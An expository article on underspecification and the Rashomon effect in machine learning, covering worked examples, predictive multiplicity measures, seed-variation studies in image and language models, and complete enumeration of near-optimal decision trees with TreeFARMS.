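# Underspecification in learned models: when many parameter settings fit the same training data equally well

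## What it means for data to leave a model undetermined

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that perform equally well on data like the training data. These models can score alike on everything their developers tested but disagree, sometimes badly, on kinds of input the data did not include. Statisticians were writing about a version of the effect by 2001, and researchers have since measured it in decision trees, large collections of trees and neural networks. If the data leave some of a model's behaviour undetermined, it may be possible to change that behaviour in a finished model without changing the rest.

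A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which in many models are also called weights. A bank's model, for example, might take an applicant's income and debts and output a probability of default. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the known answers, called labels or targets, in a collection of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. A common choice is the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples. Neural networks mostly train by gradient descent, which starts with some parameter values and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the loss fastest. The starting values and the order of the examples are usually random, and a number called the random seed determines both.

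Developers usually set some examples aside before training and test the finished model on them. These held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so this is an in-distribution test. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on more inputs of the same kind, but little evidence that it will do well on others.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term "underspecified" to the whole pipeline from raw data to finished model. A pipeline is underspecified if, with the same training data and type of model, it could return many predictors with similar expected loss on the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

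### Two weights and one data point

Suppose a model with two parameters outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and every training example has the input (1,1) and the target 2. The loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, which is zero for every pair of weights that sums to 2, such as (1,1), (2,0) and (−99,101). For the input (1,0), the model outputs $w_1$, which can be any number while the loss stays zero.

Every perfect pair has the form $(1+t,\ 1-t)$ for some number $t$. On an input $(a,b)$ the output is then

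$$a + b + t(a-b).$$

When $a=b$, $t$ drops out, so all the perfect pairs output 6 on the input (3,3), although no training example looked like that. This depends on the model's linear form, and a more flexible model might have no such guarantee. When $a$ and $b$ differ, the output changes with $t$, and the change is larger the further apart they are. This leftover freedom, in the parameters or in the predictions, is usually called slack. The slack in this model affects its predictions a great deal on some new inputs and not at all on others.

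Another million examples with the input (1,1) would not narrow the choice of weights. The weights (1,1) and (−99,101) would both get a perfect score on an in-distribution test. A stress test, which evaluates the model on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the in-distribution test does not check, would distinguish them if it included the input (1,0). Adding a training example with input (1,0) and target 0.5 would determine the weights, forcing $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1.5$.

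Training still returns some answer. Many methods prefer small weights, usually by penalizing the sum of their squares. Here that sum is $(1+t)^2+(1-t)^2 = 2+2t^2$, which is smallest at $t=0$. Using this preference as a tie-breaker gives the weights (1,1), and the model then predicts 1 for the input (1,0). The data support this prediction no more than any other value. If the penalty counted the square of $w_2$ four times as heavily, the tie-breaker would give (1.6, 0.4) and the model would predict 1.6, with exactly the same fit.

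Even without a penalty, the starting weights determine which solution gradient descent reaches. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so every step changes both by the same amount and $w_1-w_2$ stays constant. A run that starts at (0,0) ends at (1,1). A run that starts at (3,0) ends at (2.5, −0.5) and predicts 2.5 for the input (1,0). The prediction for that input therefore depends on the random seed if the seed sets the starting weights.

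Larger models have many more tie-breakers, which are harder to see. In the working manuscript *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) lists the starting point, the order of the data, and the common practice of stopping training early, which acts like an unstated penalty. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on financial forecasting, treats the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) as an implicit prior, meaning an assumption about the answer that comes with the method.

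### Ties with different origins

"Many settings, same score" covers several situations, and they have quite different consequences for anyone who wants to use or edit a model.

Different parameter settings can produce the same function. For example, a model that outputs $a \cdot b \cdot x$ behaves identically with $a=2, b=3$ and with $a=1, b=6$. Neural networks have many such equivalences. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so a layer of $k$ neurons has $k!$ equivalent arrangements, as Parikh notes. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800. No stress test can distinguish these models because they give the same output for every input. Counting parameter settings can therefore greatly overstate how much the model's behavior can vary.

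In the two-weight example, the functions agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere. Real data seldom have such a clear gap. In Parikh's example, two predictors have a correlation of about 0.99, so a model can rely on either one, or on a mixture of both, with almost no change in error. The predictors differ in a few examples, so an enormous sample would determine the weights, but in an ordinary sample, small changes to the data can change the weights dramatically.

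Noisy labels can also produce near-ties, even in the middle of the data. For example, whether a person commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on events that no record contains. Suppose one model has an error rate of 5% on clean labels and another has 9%. If each label is flipped with probability 0.4, a model with clean error $L$ has error $0.4 + 0.2L$ on the noisy labels, so the two models have error rates of 41% and 41.8%. The gap shrinks from four percentage points to 0.8.

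In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe another route to underspecification, which depends on the analyst's response to noise. Label noise raises the variance of the loss, so scores on the training data predict scores on new data less well. The analyst notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. They showed this last step empirically on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. Because the argument depends on the analyst switching to a simpler class, it is less obviously relevant to very large networks that nobody simplifies. But they also found that the near-best models tend to differ more in their predictions as label noise rises, even if the class stays the same.

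Parikh sorts the causes of underspecification by what would remove them. Statistical causes, such as noise and small samples, fade as data accumulate. Structural causes, such as swapped neurons and unmeasured variables, persist however much data of the same type is added. Procedural causes come from the practitioner's choices, such as the optimiser or a restricted class of models. Parikh cites the 2020 Google study by D'Amour and colleagues, in which changing only the random seed altered behaviour in new conditions, under both structural and procedural causes. Some double counting seems hard to avoid. In the two-weight example, for instance, the missing data create the line of solutions, and the starting point determines which solution training reaches. Parikh's structural account also relies heavily on loss surfaces with several separate valleys, but these are evidently not necessary for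 underspecification, since the two-weight loss has a single valley with a flat floor.

### Breiman's Rashomon effect

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. Breiman meant that a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that he did not claim to have noticed the effect first.

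His simplest case is linear regression. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He printed three illustrative equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. With decision trees, he could remove a random 2 to 3% of the training data and get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

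Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give a newer example using data on loan defaults from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven types of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, had test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, but they relied on the variables very differently. Scrambling a variable that measures the use of revolving credit raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% and that of boosted trees by 3%, but did not raise the loss of a two-layer additive model. Rudin and colleagues also note that the collection of good models can be tiny if a complicated function generates the labels with no noise.

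Breiman worried mostly about explanation, because when good models rely on different variables, it is unclear which variables matter. Two such models can still give every person the same prediction, so how much individual predictions differ between models has to be measured separately.

### Counting the disagreement

First comes a definition of which models count as good. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set with tolerance $\epsilon$ as

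$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the chosen class of models, $L$ is the loss, $Z$ is a randomly drawn example, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such examples, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, often the best in the class. In practice, researchers use the average over the available sample instead. If the loss is the error rate, $\epsilon = 0.01$ includes every model with an error rate within one percentage point of the reference model's.

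For the two-weight model, $\epsilon = 0.01$ allows every pair of weights whose sum lies between 1.9 and 2.1. These pairs form a narrow, infinitely long strip. Within it, the output on (1,1) can move by at most 0.1 either way, while the output on (1,0) has no limit. The strip includes (−99,101), which gradient descent from small random starting weights would practically never reach. So a Rashomon set can be much bigger than the set of models that a given pipeline could return. Underspecification concerns the latter set, which is easy to confuse with the Rashomon set.

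Predictive multiplicity is disagreement on individual inputs among models in the same Rashomon set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in part by ambiguity, the share of inputs whose prediction at least one model in the set would change:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{\#\{\, i : f(x_i) \ne f_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \text{ for some } f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon) \,\}}{n}.$$

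The numerator is the number of inputs $x_i$ for which at least one model in the Rashomon set gives a different prediction from the reference model, and $n$ is the total number of inputs. An example with three models and four inputs shows how this works.

| Input | True label | Model A (reference) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | − | + |
| 3 | − | − | − | + |
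| 4 | − | + | − | − |

Each model makes one mistake in four predictions, so all three belong to the Rashomon set even with a tolerance of zero. They agree on input 1. Replacing model A with B would change the predictions on inputs 2 and 4, and replacing it with C would change those on inputs 3 and 4. The ambiguity is 3/4 because at least one replacement would change the prediction on each of inputs 2, 3 and 4. Marx and colleagues call the largest share of predictions that any single replacement would change the discrepancy, which here is 2/4.

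Accuracy limits discrepancy. Where two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, exactly one is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That sum is at most twice the reference model's error, plus $\epsilon$. Ambiguity can exceed this limit because different models can change the predictions for different inputs.

Marx and colleagues studied a public dataset of criminal defendants compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. They found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but predicted a different outcome for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. They counted these conflicts on the same people the models were trained on, so gaps in the data's coverage are not needed to explain them. Noise in the data on reoffending probably contributes.

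All these measures keep the training data fixed. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) instead examines how much predictions would change if the same procedure were run on a different sample.

### From Rashomon to underspecification

Twenty years after Breiman's essay, Alexander D'Amour, the first author of the Google study, published a comment on it titled *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021). He describes the study as a large-scale examination of Rashomon effects under the name "underspecification", and adds that he realised only afterwards that Breiman's 100 runs of a small network were a small version of the same experiment. He loosely compares the effect to what statisticians call a lack of identification, where several causal accounts fit the same observed distribution and the observations alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

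The terminology is not fully settled. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), on clinical decisions, lists the Rashomon effect and underspecification as names for the same phenomenon. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) use "Rashomon effect" specifically for conflicting predictions, a narrower meaning than Breiman's.

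Sources also appear to disagree about whether better models solve the problem. D'Amour thinks they have not, because accuracy improved through increasingly complex classes of models, which turned out to contain many more ways to do well on a test set than people had imagined. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports that higher capacity reduces predictive multiplicity where it improves accuracy. Both can be true. If a reference model errs on 2% of inputs and the tolerance is 1%, no model in the set can disagree with it on more than 5% of inputs like those in the data. This limit does not apply to other kinds of inputs, which are the ones D'Amour has in mind.

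Breiman's partial remedy was to average many competing models. D'Amour grants that this improves stability and often accuracy, but doubts that it fixes the underlying problem. When models varied a lot on a stress test, their average could do worse than the best of them. The two-weight example helps explain why. The average of many runs whose starting weights scatter evenly around zero is close to (1,1), which is another pair on the same line, and there is no more reason to trust its prediction for the input (1,0). D'Amour prefers remedies that add something the original data lacked, such as an explicit requirement in the form of a stress test, a constraint based on knowledge of the subject, or a better design for collecting data.

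## Identical training runs that behave differently in new conditions

Early in an epidemic, health officials may have little data beyond a rising case count. D'Amour and colleagues use forecasting from such data as a simple example of underspecification, because the model has only two unknown parameters and the trade-off between them is easy to see.

The model, a textbook one known as SIR, divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible ($S$), the infected ($I$) and the recovered ($R$):

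$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to

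$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts can determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A disease that spreads fast and clears up quickly can produce the same early curve as one that spreads more slowly and lasts longer.

The forecasts separate later. Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. Then $\beta = 0.1 + 1/D$ for any $D$ one cares to pick, and an infected person infects $R_0 = \beta D = 1 + 0.1D$ others over the whole illness, as long as nearly everyone is susceptible. In the SIR model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

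$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

In a city of a million people, this gives very different peaks:

| Days infectious ($D$) | $\beta$ | $R_0$ | People infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | about 4,300 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | about 153,000 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 6 | about 535,000 |

The highest peak is more than 100 times the lowest, yet all three models would predict held-out days from the same early weeks equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting parameter values, and drawing those values from a different distribution changed the whole distribution of forecasts. More counts from the same weeks would barely help, but observing how long individual patients stay infectious would determine $D$, and therefore $\beta$.

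### Retraining with only the seed changed

A neural network with millions of parameters has no simple formula for its trade-offs, so in most of their study D'Amour and colleagues train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compare the results. They first confirm that the models score almost equally on an in-distribution test. Then they run stress tests, which measure accuracy within subgroups, accuracy on inputs from a different source, or the response to a single change in the input, such as replacing "man" with "woman".

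Stress-test results always vary a little between runs, so researchers check three things about the spread. It should be large compared with the spread on the ordinary test. It should be hard to predict from the ordinary test, since otherwise a developer could just keep the model with the best ordinary score. And it should be systematic, meaning the models differ consistently in how they handle some kind of input rather than just making scattered random errors.

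Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their accuracy on the test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two copies picked at random would differ by an average of nearly three points on the pixelated photographs and about a tenth of a point on the clean ones.

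In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for Google's research blog, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe the variation on some corrupted images as orders of magnitude larger than on standard ones. That slightly overstates the difference for pixelation, where the ratio is about 24. They also report a similar pattern in a larger network already trained on 300 million images, even though they varied the seed only during fine-tuning, the final stage of training, which adapts a trained model to a specific task.

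Models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about individual images. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of that increase is expected because ObjectNet is much harder for these networks, and two models that are both wrong can easily choose different wrong labels. The pixelation result is probably better evidence because it measures how well the copies perform, not just whether they agree.

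D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes from photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The models' performance varied more on the new camera than the standard test would suggest (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment on skin conditions, the p-value for patients with skin type II, a fair skin that burns easily, was 0.29, so chance could easily have produced the spread. D'Amour and Heller describe the skin result alongside the retinal one as "similar variation", but the skin type II result is too weak to support that description.

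The language experiments used BERT, a 2018 Google language model that developers train on general text and then fine-tune for a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues trained five general models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for reliance on gender, they checked whether a model rated a sentence about a nurse, for example, as closer to the same sentence with "a woman" in place of "a nurse" than to the version with "a man". They then measured how strongly this preference correlated with the share of women in each occupation. Among models with similar accuracy on the task, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The differences were partly systematic, because models fine-tuned from the same general model tended to behave alike.

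Simple linear models can have the same problem, even with no random seed in training. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Variants that sit close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so several of them can represent the same stretch of DNA. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by choosing randomly among these interchangeable variants. They fitted the scores to British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, and tested them on other British participants and on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two test groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the same in both. Choosing the best score for British participants was therefore almost no help in finding a good one for the others, which is perhaps the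 clearest case of unpredictability in the study.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Equally accurate models differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and on the hospital's routines, such as when staff order tests. The researchers varied the type of network unit as well as the seed, so the result is about small design choices in general.

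All these experiments can underestimate underspecification. Changing the seed reveals only the models that one pipeline usually produces, and those may share an arbitrary tendency, as runs of the two-weight model do when they all start at (0,0). A narrow spread between seeds is therefore only weak evidence against underspecification, although a wide spread is good evidence for it.

### When the data reward the wrong feature

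Models also sometimes fail in new conditions because a feature that improves performance on the training data is useless or harmful later. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from underspecification. In the version of their study published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, they attribute such failures to a "structural mismatch" between the training and deployment domains.

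Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. If the mark adds information that is not visible in the lungs, a model that uses it might have an error rate of 8%, and a model that ignores it 11%. Training will then produce models that use the mark, whatever the seed, and these models will also score better on an in-distribution test. At another hospital, where the mark is unrelated to illness, they will all fail in much the same way. A developer who removes the mark will get a worse score on the original data.

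Now suppose that the mark only repeats what the lungs already show, so both models fit the data equally well, with an error rate of 8%. One seed may produce a model that relies on the mark and another a model that relies on the lungs, and only the second will work at the new hospital. The distinction matters for editing because only in this case can the developer get the better model without losing accuracy on the original data.

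If all 50 copies rely on the mark, they do so either because it lowers their error or because the training method happens to favor it. Retraining alone does not always distinguish these cases. A more direct test is to train a model without access to the mark and see whether its error rises.

Real failures often combine a problem shared by all runs with differences between them. ResNet-50 generally does much worse on corrupted images than on clean ones, whatever the seed. Seed variation explains only how much individual copies differ around that shared drop. In the BERT experiment, even the lowest correlation with gender was about 0.3. Something common to all the runs, probably including the training text, seems to produce a link between gender and occupation, while the strength of the link depends on the seed.

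### Seed variation in newer language models

The networks in that study are old by 2026 standards. Evidence on newer language models comes mostly from small ones, because training a large model from scratch many times is very expensive.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, which made 50 with the existing ones: ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable. Only two of the runs stood out as unusual, both of them at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in the training loss.

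The individual answers were much less stable. To compare them, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

On two science tests where the models did better than guessing, kappa settled at about 0.5. If four possible answers are equally popular, two models agree on 25% of the questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5%. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models had learned less.

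Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) offer an explanation for this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They trained models from five seeds at each of the same five sizes and compared the probabilities each model gave to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Between training steps 16 and 256, when the models were learning little more than how common each token is, they became more alike. They then began to use the surrounding text in different ways and grew apart until about step 2,000, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

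Models with different seeds made similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only 4,662 tokens, all from English text held out from the training collection, so these differences appeared even on in-distribution text.

Even a little randomness seems to be enough to make training runs turn out differently. For models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates the standard deviation of the final loss at 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order vary, 0.0076 when only the starting weights vary, and 0.0072 when only the data order varies. If the two sources added up independently, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five runs, so the values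 are rough, but either source alone produces most of the variation seen when both vary.

Overall scores also vary little between seeds in a somewhat larger model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. Training the model on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. The extra training also improved the model's ability to repeat earlier text word for word with two seeds, but slightly reduced it with the third. A developer with one run could trust the gain in average score but might be wrong about the effect on repetition.

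Whether disagreement fades as models grow is the subject of Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They pool the predictions of several models and measure how far, on average, the individual models are from the pool. This spread shrinks with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20 in families of models that differ only in their seeds. The decline is slow. Halving the disagreement would take a model 32 times as large at the upper end of that range and nearly 6,000 times as large at the lower end. More training data made little difference after an early stage, at least in the small character-level models on which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could test it.

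They also measured the spread on specialised material: music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal mathematical proofs. Disagreement was higher there than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times higher, but it still fell as model size increased. Of these results, this is the closest to D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests. It suggests that their basic finding still holds for language models, since even among larger models disagreement is greatest on unfamiliar inputs.

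Disagreement between seeds reveals only part of what models get wrong, because the spread is zero when models from every seed make the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that these shared errors shrink faster than the spread as models grow, so the part that varies with the seed makes up an increasing fraction of the avoidable error. That fraction depends on how unpredictable language is, which nobody knows exactly, but the measured spread does not.

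Another of their experiments has implications for anyone who starts from a single finished model. They let several runs share the first part of their training and then continue separately, with the remaining data in different orders. The fraction of the spread lost, compared with fully independent runs, was approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the runs share. Runs that separate halfway lose about 63% of the spread. When the runs trained only small add-on matrices and kept the rest of the network frozen, a common way to save computation, the spread was two to four times smaller again. Varying the seed only during fine-tuning, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the larger image network, may therefore miss much of the slack. Pushing the models apart on purpose was not much use either. An extra penalty for similarity did increase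 their disagreement, but it also made each model worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them.

The evidence on social bias is harder to interpret. In the Pythia runs, scores on gender-bias tests varied a lot between seeds, as the BERT results would suggest. But van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes mostly from unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written questions, rather than from real differences between the models. Unreliable tests could also explain part of the range from 0.3 to 0.7 in the BERT experiment. BERT models with the same general training behaved alike, which is evidence against pure measurement noise but does not show that the test measures bias well. None of these newer studies ran the full retraining protocol on models as large as the leading commercial ones, so the slow decline with size can only be extrapolated to them.

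### Training data that omit part of the input range

When a model is trained on web text, it is difficult to know what the training data left out. Small networks that learn exact rules avoid this problem, since the experimenter can remove a known part of the range from the training data and check every answer. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spec2Weights*, a project mainly about using a language model to write a small network's weights directly from a description of the task.

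In one experiment, networks learned to name the day of the week for a given date. They were trained on dates from 1900 to 2099 and tested on dates from other centuries between 1600 and 2399. In one version, each possible digit of the century had its own input, which was 1 if the digit was present and 0 otherwise. Some of these inputs were 0 in every training example.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the weights attached to such an input learn nothing from the data. The slope of the loss for a weight in the first layer is the value of its input multiplied by an error signal:

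$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ik}} = \delta_i x_k.$$

Here $W_{ik}$ connects input $k$ to unit $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the error signal at that unit. If $x_k$ is always 0, the slope is always 0. Under several common training methods, the weight therefore stays at its random starting value or shrinks by a factor that depends only on the training settings. Adding more dates from the same two centuries would not change this.

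Replacing those weights with any other numbers would not change any answer for the years 1900 to 2099, because the weights are always multiplied by zero for those years. It could completely change the answers for other centuries.

The trained networks got 6.7% to 15.4% of dates right in the unseen centuries, where guessing would get 14.3%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the unused inputs were to blame by representing the century as a single number, whose input is active throughout training. Accuracy was even lower, between 0.6% and 2.9%.

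A score so far below guessing suggests a consistent mistake. One plausible explanation is that the networks treated every later century like the 2000s and every earlier one like the 1900s. A network that did this would get almost every date wrong. From March 2000 to March 2100, for example, the weekday of a given date moves back by two days, and dates in the other unseen centuries also fall on different weekdays than in the century the network would treat them as. Networks trained from different seeds could all make this mistake and give the same wrong answers, so retraining would reveal very little of the problem.

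A network of the same design, with weights written by the language model, got every date from 1600 to 2399 right after a person corrected one constant, so the architecture was not the obstacle. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is deliberately unequal, because the language model had read the rule and the trained networks had seen only examples.

A second part of their proof applies to any learning method. Two tax schedules might be identical up to an income of $600,000 and differ by four percentage points above it. If all the training examples have incomes below $500,000, a method with no randomness must return the same model for both schedules. At an income of $1.1 million the correct taxes differ by $20,000, so the model must be wrong by at least $10,000 for one of them. A better optimiser cannot prevent this error, which can be avoided only with information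 from outside the examples, such as the text of the tax law.

A network can fail even when the symbols in its input are familiar and only their combinations are new. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks to read Roman numerals from 1 to 999 and tested them on numerals from 1,000 to 3,999. The networks got 0% right with every seed. The letter M did occur in training, but only inside CM, the numeral for 900, and never at the start of a numeral or before another M. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have no theorem for this failure.

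## Listing every near-optimal decision tree

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a defendant has more than three prior offences, and the next question depends on the answer. Each path ends in a leaf, and the tree outputs the same number, called the leaf value, for every input that reaches that leaf. The leaf value is usually the most common label among the leaf's training examples, or the share of them with a positive label.

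Most programs build a tree greedily. CART, a method that Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, picks the question that best separates the labels, splits the examples by their answers and repeats the process in each part. It never revisits an earlier question, and it returns a single tree.

Small trees allow something that most other models do not, which is a complete list of the Rashomon set. The weights of a linear model or a neural network can take any value, so there are usually infinitely many near-optimal settings. A tree that asks at most $d$ questions in a row about $k$ yes-or-no features can have only finitely many shapes. It is either a single leaf or a choice of first question with a smaller tree on each side, so the number of shapes is

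$$N_d(k) = 1 + k\,N_{d-1}(k-1)^2, \qquad N_0 = 1.$$

For 20 features and four levels of questions, this gives about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees, the figure cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). No computer could check that many trees one at a time. But a tree's errors are the sum of the errors in its branches, so a program can work on each branch separately and rule out huge groups of trees at once.

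In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) used this property to produce the first complete lists for real datasets, with an algorithm called TreeFARMS.

### Which trees qualify

TreeFARMS gives a tree $t$ the score

$$\text{Obj}(t) = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{n} + \lambda H_t,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $H_t$ is the number of leaves and $\lambda$ is a penalty that the user chooses. Lower scores are better. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the examples. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most

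$$\theta = (1+\epsilon)\,\text{Obj}(t_{\text{best}}).$$

Suppose the best tree has five leaves and an error rate of 15%, for a score of 0.20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.22. A tree with three leaves and an error rate of 19% just qualifies, but one with seven leaves and an error rate of 15.5% scores 0.225 and is excluded, although it makes fewer errors. The set depends on the penalty as well as accuracy. The tolerance is proportional to the best score, so it becomes very strict when the best tree is nearly perfect.

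### How TreeFARMS builds the list

TreeFARMS first runs an older program, GOSDT, to find the best possible score, which determines $\theta$. It then grows trees from the root. A partial tree has some finished leaves and some open ones that the program may still split. At best, later questions will sort every example in the open leaves correctly, so any completed version of the tree must score at least

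$$b = \frac{\text{errors in finished leaves}}{n} + \lambda H_t.$$

If $b$ is greater than $\theta$, TreeFARMS discards the partial tree and every tree that extends it. This never discards a near-optimal tree, because the extensions keep the errors in the finished leaves and have at least as many leaves. In the example above, a partial tree with two leaves, one of which is finished and misclassifies 21% of all the examples, has a bound of 0.23, so none of its extensions can get below 0.22.

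TreeFARMS makes the bound stricter in two ways. First, it adds the errors that no tree can avoid because some examples have identical features but different labels. If seven defendants with the same recorded features reoffend and three do not, any tree makes at least three errors on that group. Second, any further split adds at least one leaf, so the program stops splitting once the bound plus $\lambda$ exceeds $\theta$. GOSDT uses similar checks, but it compares each bound with the best score found so far, which would eliminate the near-optimal trees. TreeFARMS compares each bound with $\theta$ instead, and it turns off two of GOSDT's shortcuts that would also eliminate near-optimal trees.

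TreeFARMS also avoids solving the same subproblem twice. Asking about age and then prior offences can lead to the same group of examples as asking in the opposite order. It identifies each subproblem by its examples, written as a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and reuses the solution whenever another path leads to the same string.

Finally, it stores trees in groups. With $n$ examples, the error can take only $n+1$ values, so enormous numbers of trees share the same score. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten examples, a threshold of 0.40 and a first question that sends five examples each way. There are five possible trees on the left and three on the right, and the score of a whole tree is the sum of its two halves:

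| | Right half scores 0.20 (1 tree) | Right half scores 0.10 (2 trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Left half scores 0.30 (1 tree) | 0.50, excluded | 0.40, 2 trees |
| Left half scores 0.20 (2 trees) | 0.40, 2 trees | 0.30, 4 trees |
| Left half scores 0.10 (2 trees) | 0.30, 2 trees | 0.20, 4 trees |

Six additions are enough to check all 15 combinations, and 14 trees qualify. The program stores references to the groups of halves rather than 14 separate trees, and does the same at every level below. If it also stores the number of trees in each group, it can draw one at random without writing out the whole list. This is useful for COMPAS, the ProPublica data on criminal defendants, whose Rashomon set with $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$ contains about $10^{12}$ trees, too many to fit in memory.

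### How large the sets are

Xin and colleagues report run times and the number of trees found per second, which together give the approximate size of each set. All of these runs used $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.10$, except the one on voting records, which used $\epsilon = 0.15$.

| Dataset | Examples | Yes-or-no features | Run time | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2, an artificial benchmark | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million |
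| Congressional voting records | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |
| Coupons for expensive restaurants | 1,417 | 15 | 5 minutes | 440 million |
| Coupons for bars | 1,913 | 15 | 4 minutes | 5 million |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
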